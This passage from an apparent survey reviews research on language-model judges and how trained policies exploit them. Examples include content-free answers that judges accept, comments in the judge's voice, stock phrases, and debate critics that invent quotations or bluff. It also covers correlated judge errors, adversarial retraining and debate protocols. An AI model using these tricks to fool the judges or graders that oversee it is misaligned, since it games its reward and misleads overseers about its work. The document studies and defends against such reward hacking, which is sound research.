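Using better models as judges does not make a panel more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

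Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. Their judges had to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

| Panel | Average accuracy of members | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
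| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Combining GPT, Claude and Grok scored about one point above their average. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did with one another (0.42 and 0.40), while a frontier model and a small one shared very few (0.07). Adding the small models therefore doubled the effective number of judges, but the panel of 11 was less accurate than the best three because the small models made so many errors that their independence helped little. On a second dataset, about safety, the panel of 11 did best.

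The cause of the shared errors is unclear. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each pair, the correlation among frontier models on RewardBench hardly changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and decision models, a different kind of automated judge. It suggests several possible causes, including shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

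### Three model families against a trained policy

None of these panels was tested on a policy trained to fool a judge. Zhou gave a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B the answers of a Qwen policy that had been trained on grade-school mathematics against its own verdicts. The panel accepted an answer only if all three models did.

After training, the panel still accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the run that Zhou reports in most detail. In that run, Qwen accepted 91% of the wrong answers, Llama 57% and Gemma 92%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 47% of the time. Adding Qwen and Gemma to Llama made almost no difference, since the panel accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers as Llama alone (55% and 57%) and of correct answers (64% and 65%).

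Shared errors are only part of the explanation. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, compared with the 24% it would have accepted if the judges' errors had been independent. Training narrowed the gap, but only because each judge had become so easy to fool that making their errors independent would no longer have helped much.

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the policy's accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. When the policy had trained against its own verdicts alone, Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%. An error that only Qwen accepts gets no reward from a unanimous panel, so the policy has to find errors that judges accept more generally. The comparison is rough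 because the two experiments used different numbers of test questions, and because Qwen3-14B is not fully independent of a panel that includes another Qwen model.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a panel of judges failed more slowly. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same kind of problem and asked four models from different developers whether each answer was correct. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each model gave to "Yes". This is stricter than averaging the probabilities, because one confident "No" lowers the reward a great deal. Accuracy improved at first, as it did with a single judge, but with prolonged training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had returned to stock phrases and formulaic reasoning that most of the judges endorsed.

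### Why counting approvals can't remove a shared error

Zhou also proves that the problem extends beyond unanimity to any rule that depends only on the accept-or-reject verdicts, accepts when all the judges accept, and never switches to rejection because one more judge accepts. Majority voting is one such rule.

The main assumption is that wrong answers vary in a single quality, their plausibility $s$, and that every judge responds to it. Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. The proof also assumes that the judges decide independently at a given plausibility. Zhou considers this assumption favorable to a unanimous panel, because any further tendency to err together would lead the panel to accept more wrong answers.

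To see why the result holds, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each judge, and let the judge accept if its number is no greater than $q_i(s)$. Then keep the numbers fixed and make the answer more plausible. Some judges may switch from rejecting to accepting, but none can switch back, so the panel can't switch back either. A more plausible wrong answer therefore passes at least as often as a less plausible one. Since the panel accepts whenever all its judges do,

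$$P(\text{panel accepts} \mid s) \;\ge\; \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If three judges each accept the most plausible errors 95% of the time, at least 86% of those errors get through under any rule of this kind.

The same model explains why panels do worse than their members' error rates suggest. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are plausible and each of three judges accepts 90% of them, while the other half are implausible and each judge accepts 10%. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 36.5% of the time, and nearly all of those answers are plausible. If the policy learns to write only plausible wrong answers, the share accepted by all three rises to 73%.

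The result holds only if the policy can find wrong answers that every judge accepts. If one judge rejects 95% of even the most plausible errors, a panel that requires unanimous approval passes at most 5% of them. The assumptions would also fail if a judge became more likely to reject polished answers, or if the judges responded to different features, such as one to length and another to citations.

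The proof also doesn't cover the mean minus a disagreement penalty, because raising one judge's score can lower the reward. With $\lambda$ at 1, raising one of three scores of 6 to 9 lowers the reward from 6 to 5. But this rule fails in the same case, when an argument fools all the judges equally and there is no disagreement to penalize.

### Disagreement as a warning

Growing disagreement among judges suggests that a policy has moved away from the text they learned from, so it can also serve as a warning. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the variance among the five judges' scores grew about two and a half times when a policy trained against their mean with noisy labels, but only by about 20% with a disagreement penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that judges' rankings of a policy's outputs agreed less as training went on.

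A judge kept out of the reward can help show whether a policy is exploiting the judge it trains against. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a policy to solve mathematics problems in more varied ways, with a Qwen judge supplying the reward. A GPT judge gave higher variety scores than Qwen to policies that had not trained against Qwen, but Qwen gave the higher scores to every policy that had. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias shifts a judge's scores by a fixed amount, so what matters is whether the gap between two judges grows.

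Agreement between judges, on the other hand, is only weak evidence that their scores are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. If five judges each give an argument an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five may be overrating it. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can tell the cases apart. Checking for disagreement would not have flagged the policies that learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b and also received high scores from GPT-4.1.

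### When another judge helps

Panels do best when the optimization is mild. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among several models to pick one of 12 answers written by a large Qwen model. This beat a single-model verifier on all seven benchmarks, by 1 to 27 points, and the paper attributes the gain to errors that the models did not share. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to mathematics problems. Together they picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did, and they overrated their picks by less. None of the other rules tried for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean, but with only 120 test questions and a policy that was right 3% of the time, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

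The rule for combining judges may matter more in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical and scientific questions, with judges grading its answers against rubrics. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. The researchers then gave confident judges more weight and, in each training update, left out the answers the judges disagreed on most. Training this way beat training with any single judge on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key. Because disputed answers are left out, the model gains nothing from fooling only some of the judges, but it still earns the full reward for answers that fool all of them.

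Adding judges therefore protects against random noise and individual quirks, provided that the new judges are reasonably accurate. Catching convincing errors requires at least one judge that rejects them for a reason the others lack, and a rule that lets this judge overrule the rest. For example, Zhou's judge that wrote down its own answer first rejected nearly all wrong answers. A panel that included it and accepted only unanimously approved answers would also reject nearly all wrong ones, and the other members would mainly reject additional correct answers. For arguments, a judge that looks up the figures could do the same, but only against invented figures.

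## Training the judge on the outputs that fooled it

In adversarial judge training, developers try to remove a judge's errors, which adding more judges to a panel leaves in place. They find bad outputs that the judge scores highly, label them as bad, retrain the judge with these examples included, and then look for outputs that fool the new judge.

Developers have to keep retraining the judge on new outputs that fool it, because the same judge can miss more wrong answers as the model it grades improves. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share of wrong answers one reference-free judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

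Methods differ mainly in where the bad outputs come from. Developers can make them by hand or with a simple rule, train a separate policy to fool the judge, or keep labeling what the current policy writes.

### Answers with nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to a stock opening phrase with no solution after it, and the judge kept accepting them even though it was given the correct answer. The researchers then tested ten content-free responses on a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. Some responses were only punctuation or a blank space, and others were phrases that introduce a solution, with none following.

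| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the same answers and 20,000 content-free ones | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To make the 20,000 extra examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve problems from the training set, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled every one incorrect. Nobody had to read them, because a first sentence usually just restates the problem. The retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as the version trained without the extra examples (a kappa of 0.90 compared with 0.91), so it had not simply become stricter.

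The judges in the last two rows differ only in the extra examples, so comparing them shows the effect of those examples. Most of the improvement over plain Qwen2.5-7B came from training on the ordinary graded answers.

The extra examples also protected against little else. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched automatically for other short responses that a policy might plausibly write and that judges accept. At least one of these fooled Zhao's retrained judge on 2–10% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 2–11% for the judge without the extra examples.

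Li and colleagues then retrained a judge on the responses they had found, and learned that variety matters more than quantity. They sorted the responses into nine types and retrained the judge, Omni-Judge, on ten responses that covered every type. Its false-positive rate on responses found with other model families fell from 30% to 4%. When they instead picked the ten responses that had worked on the most questions, the rate rose to 98%. Retraining on fifty responses, 41 of them from two types, raised it to almost 100%. Each mixture was tested with only about one training run, but the differences are very large.

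They also tested how retraining the judge affects policy training, using a small Qwen policy on mathematics problems and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge that was given the answers. Five of 10 runs with the original judge collapsed into responses that it wrongly accepted, compared with none of 10 with the retrained judge. The average number of wrongly accepted responses fell from 655 to 42 out of 8,000. Most of the original judge's errors were on empty responses, which policies had learned to produce during training. The retrained judge rejected nearly all of these, although the researchers had not collected them for its training, so retraining can protect against an exploit that closely resembles a known one.

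### Training a policy to find the judge's errors

A rule for making bad answers covers only the kinds that somebody has thought of. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find new ones. It writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and earns

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where $r_1$ is the score from the judge under attack, $r_2$ is the score from a second judge, and $T(x)$ is the average score that the first judge gives to ordinary answers. An answer that scores below $T(x)$ earns much less than any answer above it. With $\lambda$ at 10, an answer that scores 1 from the first judge and −2 from the second earns 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 earns −7. The policy therefore looks for answers that the first judge likes and the second can't stand.

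Bukharin and colleagues kept the answers with unusually large disagreement and paired each with an ordinary answer, which they labeled as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new judge from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Before retraining, the method had found errors in three of the best reward models of the time. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the errors, depending on the model. The errors were crude. One judge gave high scores to answers with gibberish in the middle, and another to answers without punctuation.

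With a judge trained on real human preferences, retraining let policies keep improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary judge. In the experiment with a gold model, though, peak quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit is that quality falls later, which is very useful to a developer who can't tell where the peak is. The process took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the errors were too similar.

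The second judge's low score serves as the label in this loop, so no person labels anything. This works only when the judges disagree sharply. Among answers from the attacking policy, the more the judges disagreed, the lower the true quality tended to be (a correlation of −0.70), but among ordinary answers the two were almost unrelated (−0.05). An answer that fools both judges never enters the training data, so this method, like a panel of judges, misses the errors that the judges share.

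### Relabeling the policy's own outputs

A policy trained to attack a judge may mostly produce gibberish that an ordinary policy would never write. Developers can avoid this by labeling the ordinary policy's outputs instead, and labeling new ones whenever the policy changes.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this with very small models and, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger gold model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new judge, and trained a policy against it. The gap between the judge's score and the gold score shrank over the rounds. The gains mostly leveled off after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

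Two practical details made a large difference. Judges did best when trained on data from every round so far, not just the newest. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also safest, because a policy that had learned to exploit an earlier judge often failed to recover when the judge improved.

Fresh labels can't make up for a judge that is too weak. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which a search repeatedly altered computer programs and kept whichever version the judge scored highest. It reports a true score of 0.178 with a frozen judge, 0.297 with a judge corrected every round, and 0.869 with a fully reliable checker. The corrected judge went from overrating the programs to underrating them, and it was still much worse than the checker at recognizing good ones.

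Training the writer and the judge together brings a further risk. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains one model to do both jobs, describes how the model can end up writing empty solutions if it practices judging on pairs of wrong solutions, because empty ones are very easy to judge correctly.

### A critic that chooses what to check

Labeling every output is expensive when each contains dozens of claims. Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic (RLAC), from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trains a critic to choose which claim to check. On the task of writing short biographies, it works like this:

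1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a fact that it thinks is probably wrong.
3. An outside validator, the automatic fact-checker FactScore, compares that fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is right, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models train by direct preference optimization, the policy on which biographies passed and the critic on which of several suggestions exposed a real error.

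This differs from debate training, where a judge's verdict decides whether the critic was right.

The reason that one check can replace many is that a biography is free of errors only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if biography $a$ of person $s$ passes check $c$, and 0 otherwise. Training then aims for

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,c)\big]$$

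With a perfect critic, a single check would reveal whether the biography contained any error. By the end of training, an eight-sentence biography contained about 27 facts, three of them wrong, so a critic that chose a fact at random would find an error only 11% of the time.

The table gives the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, tested on 50 people who were not in the training set.

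| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC matched exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. Its two-point lead means little in a test on biographies of 50 people, and the exhaustively checked biographies contained slightly more correct facts. The count of checks excludes the computation needed to train and run the critic. FactScore supplied both the reward and the final grade, so a false claim that FactScore accepts would count as correct in both training and evaluation.

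Wu and colleagues also tested failures in parts of the system, using the smaller Qwen3-4B. With a critic that never trained, the share of correct facts was 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained critic. But the policy reached that share by making fewer claims, and its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic. When the validator's answers were random, the share fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619, so the critic's usefulness depends on the validator's accuracy.

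RLAC also includes experiments on programming, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. Over a few rounds, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34%, as the policy learned what the critic tended to test for. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training.

### New exploits for old

Skeptics object that retraining removes only the exploits already found, leaving the policy to find others. The best evidence is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). They trained a counseling chatbot against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, while the chatbot's score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. The chatbot had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as starting about 60% of its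 replies with "Okay".

Baldo and colleagues listed 20 such habits and built about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of them. They added these to the 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. The next policy also exploited the new model, mostly through different habits. The old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data (78.5% and 78.6%), so accuracy on that data didn't reveal that the new model could be exploited.

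*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found a similar pattern with automatic edits. It measured how often a long series of small edits could raise a rejected answer's score above the preferred answer's. Training the judge on several kinds of edit cut the success rate of simple character and word changes from 93% to 63%. For swapping in other plausible words, a kind of edit left out of the training, the rate fell only from 99% to 97%, though the attack needed more edits. Policies trained with the more robust judge were slightly better, winning about 46% of comparisons with policies trained on the ordinary judge and losing about 43%. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) generates a judge's failures by steering a language model towards them, and it also doesn't claim to find them all.

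Baldo's experiment is a slightly unfair test of retraining. It had only one round, whereas Bukharin's attack took two rounds to defeat and Wolf's judges improved over three. The preferred replies in the new pairs also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new model would have learned any of the original's errors that were not on the list.

The best reply to the skeptics is that a judge only needs to be free of the errors that a policy will come across before training ends. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports this, concluding that policies exploit a judge's inflated scores only for behavior they can reach. In one of its experiments, a policy trained for 150 steps against an LLM judge scored 0.865 on an exact check, nearly the same as the 0.871 from training on the exact check itself. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that policies exploit the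 flaws they encounter most often.

On this view, the corrections have to arrive while the policy is training. Baldo and colleagues' own method does this without retraining the judge. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's outputs along with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller model checks every output against that list. The reward becomes

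$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed habits in } y)$$

| | Peak, reward model alone | Late in training | Peak, with penalties | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling benchmark | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing benchmark | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Quality rose higher with the penalties and fell less afterwards. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, which could have inflated the result, but another model, Kimi K3, also favored the policy trained with penalties. The method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared, and only if GLM 5.2 identifies it as bad. For example, "okay" spread as fast as before until a penalty covered it.

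### Deciding which arguments are unsound

Most of these methods had an easy source of labels. Zhao's negatives contained no solution, Wu's validator could consult Wikipedia, Wolf's gold model was correct by definition, and Bukharin's errors were crude enough for a second judge to reject. None of these sources helps much with a fluent, well-organized argument about rent control. A validator could look up the argument's figures, but somebody would still have to decide whether they support the conclusion and whether the argument omits a better explanation.

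*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a judge to tell a policy's answers from human ones, using both recent and older outputs of the policy. The labels are free and unlimited, but they record who wrote an answer, not whether it is right. The method relies on a separate verifier to check correctness, and a developer working with arguments does not have one.

Experts can supply labels, but they often disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly on the quality of chatbot replies even though they shared a calibrated scoring guide. The experts who rated debate arguments for Wachsmuth and colleagues did not agree much more closely.

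The loop also gives labelers the hardest cases, since it selects outputs that fooled a judge. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, people accepted most of the trained policy's wrong answers. If those people were labeling data for a new judge, they would label most of the errors as good, and retraining would entrench them. Hiring more labelers and taking a majority vote could make this worse, because a majority is more likely than one person to accept an error that fools most people.

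Sound arguments can also be mislabeled as bad. Zahraei and colleagues found that language models mark down good arguments for conclusions they don't believe. If a developer uses a second judge's low score as the label, as Bukharin and colleagues did, the training data will include some sound arguments for unpopular conclusions as bad examples. The retrained judge will then penalize a policy for making them.

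Developers can get more reliable labels by asking a narrower question, such as whether a quotation appears in the source. A judge retrained on those labels should catch more invented quotations, but it would still miss real quotations used selectively, like some of those in Wen's experiments.

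## The view that an opposing critic keeps a weak judge accurate

A judge that can't tell whether an argument is sound may still be able to tell whether a specific objection to it is right. Debate training relies on this by having a critic attack the policy's answer before the judge decides which of them to reward. The judge can stay weak and frozen because the critic is supposed to do the harder work of finding the flaw. Wu and colleagues' RLAC used an outside validator to decide whether the critic was right. Debate leaves that decision to the judge, so the critic can also earn reward by fooling the judge.

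### Why a lie should be easier to expose than to defend

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The case for the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models that train by playing against each other should learn to be honest.

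Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport but can easily understand the objection. The debate follows a single line of dispute and skips whatever the two sides don't dispute, so it can be short even when the full case for an answer would be very long.

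In another of their examples, with numbers added here for illustration, Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie below 500 and how many above, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

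Irving and colleagues prove a general version. Let $H$ be a judge that can carry out only computations of manageable length (polynomial time, in the language of complexity theory). Alice can win the debate on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

This means Alice can open with a statement $x_0$ and then answer every reply Bob could make, until the judge sides with her. A judge alone can answer questions in the class P, and one that checks a single model's answers can handle NP. With debate, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. The result assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake at the end. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy for debates with human judges, not as a guarantee.

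They also tested a toy version on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, identified the digit 59% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then revealed the three pixels that best helped their case. The honest player won 89% of the time, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. But the players could not lie about the pixels, and arguments rarely come with evidence that nobody can fake.

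### Tests with untrained debaters

In 2024, two groups tested debate between existing language models that they had not trained to win. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. For comparison, they also had a single consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer out of two.

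| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The more important finding for training was that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate when lone consultants did. Khan and colleagues increased persuasiveness by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that another model, which also hadn't seen the story, rated most likely to convince a judge. In debates, this improved the judges' accuracy because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill.

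This depended on a quotation checker. The researchers warn that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate more broadly, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every set. Debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, while the weakest judge and the judge as strong as the debaters both did worse. More persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate.

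In the 2024 tests, when a lone consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges were about equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. More encouragingly, with an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, though also a few more of the right ones. A policy trained against such a judge would therefore receive less reward for defending wrong answers. But neither group trained debaters on the judge's verdicts in 2024, so neither tested this prediction.

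### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most direct test so far. They trained a model of roughly Gemini 2.5 Flash's ability on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

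The same policy wrote solutions as Alice and criticized them as Bob, and could reason privately first in either role. The judge decided eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers compared this with a baseline in which Alice faced the judge without Bob, and with training on the true answers.

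They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts match the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = D\,\sqrt{\frac{s\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-p)}}$$

$D$ is the judge's discrimination (its acceptance rate on correct answers minus its rate on wrong ones), $s$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $p$ is the share the judge accepts. $D$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

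Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. Alice had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions before training was a third complete, and in nearly all of them later. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

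With Bob, the MCC stayed roughly stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The two-point gain is small and comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. The researchers give a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Debate also needed more training steps, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice.

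Holding the peak matters more than raising it, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't have known to stop the baseline at 72.6%.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions side by side, and the policy learned to exploit it faster. In the other, Alice had to write in short numbered steps, and accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Another experiment suggests why policies learn to hack the judge so easily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, while the rewards of the policy trained with the judge alone carried over to them better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. Yue and Vance similarly found that policies trained on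 factual questions carried the form of a rewarded answer over to new questions, but not the facts.

The researchers also tried to make debate fail by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They call this a fairly mild test, since instructions are easier to override than habits a model has learned.

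### A weaker judge and a third turn

If a critic can make up for a judge's weakness, debate should help most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. To test this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Policies exploited this judge sooner than the stronger one. Bob's criticism slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a third turn, in which Alice answered the criticism, slowed it more. Alice then became nearly as accurate as with the stronger judge and two turns. The third turn had made no difference with the stronger judge.

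The debates themselves were less impressive. In the two-turn version, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that Alice had misread the question. In the three-turn version, Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than in the two-turn version, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

### How the critic exploits the judge

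Bob's criticisms had to be kept short even with the stronger judge. In early experiments without a length limit, they grew much longer and won on almost every problem, and, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. The limits worked, but a critic with only 100 words may fail to explain a subtle error clearly.

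Short criticisms weren't necessarily honest. Some pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but rarely did by the end. One version of Bob's instructions described the role as an honest broker whose first duty was to the truth, but this made no difference to what Bob learned.

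This is because Bob's reward is one minus Alice's, so he gets as much for defeating a correct solution as for exposing a wrong one. Once three quarters of Alice's solutions are correct, an honest critic would get almost no reward for those three quarters.

Honesty is also hard to teach. In a separate experiment with the answer key, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for classifying solutions as correct or wrong, and Bob learned to do it reasonably well. Progress was slow when they instead rewarded Bob for bringing the frozen judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

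Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both proposer and critic on easier mathematics problems. The proposer also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to use harsh, baseless criticism to persuade the judge to reject correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with the solution and then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which they think led the experimenters to restrict its reasoning. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained had more left to learn about solving problems and criticizing solutions. The different word limits may also matter, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

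### Why an exploitative critic can still be useful

A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose, for example, that half of a policy's answers are correct, and that a harsh critic makes the judge much less likely to accept an answer, correct or not.

| | No critic | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate on correct answers | 90% | 30% |
| Acceptance rate on wrong answers | 60% | 5% |
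| Verdicts that are right | 65% | 62.5% |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |
| MCC | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Correct answers, as a share of those accepted | 60% | 86% |

With the harsh critic, the judge rejects 70% of correct answers, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on its verdicts. But a correct answer is now six times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, up from one and a half times. Common reinforcement learning methods compare each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so lowering all rewards by the same amount changes nothing. The policy learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, and most of that difference remains.

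The example also shows that the MCC can stay stable even when the critic talks the judge out of most correct answers. Kenton and colleagues' measure would hardly change in this case, although it would fall if the critic were equally effective against correct and wrong answers.

In training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to write more like it, while rejecting a correct one loses an opportunity to learn, though the policy can still earn the reward on another attempt. A critic can therefore help if it stops the judge from accepting many wrong answers, even if it also makes the judge reject more correct ones. This has a limit, because if Bob wins every time, every answer earns the same reward and Alice has nothing to learn from. That may be what happened when Bob could write as much as he liked.

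Kenton and colleagues accept a dishonest Bob for a related reason. After training, users see only Alice's first answer, and the developers discard Bob and any later turns. The researchers compare Bob to a defense attorney, who makes the best case for a client whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve. In one run with the weaker judge, the researchers told Bob to mislead it, and Bob kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge performed worse, but Alice's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary Bob. Still, the researchers say Bob's tricks don't inspire confidence, and they list reducing them among their next steps.

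### Whether the critic has to be trained

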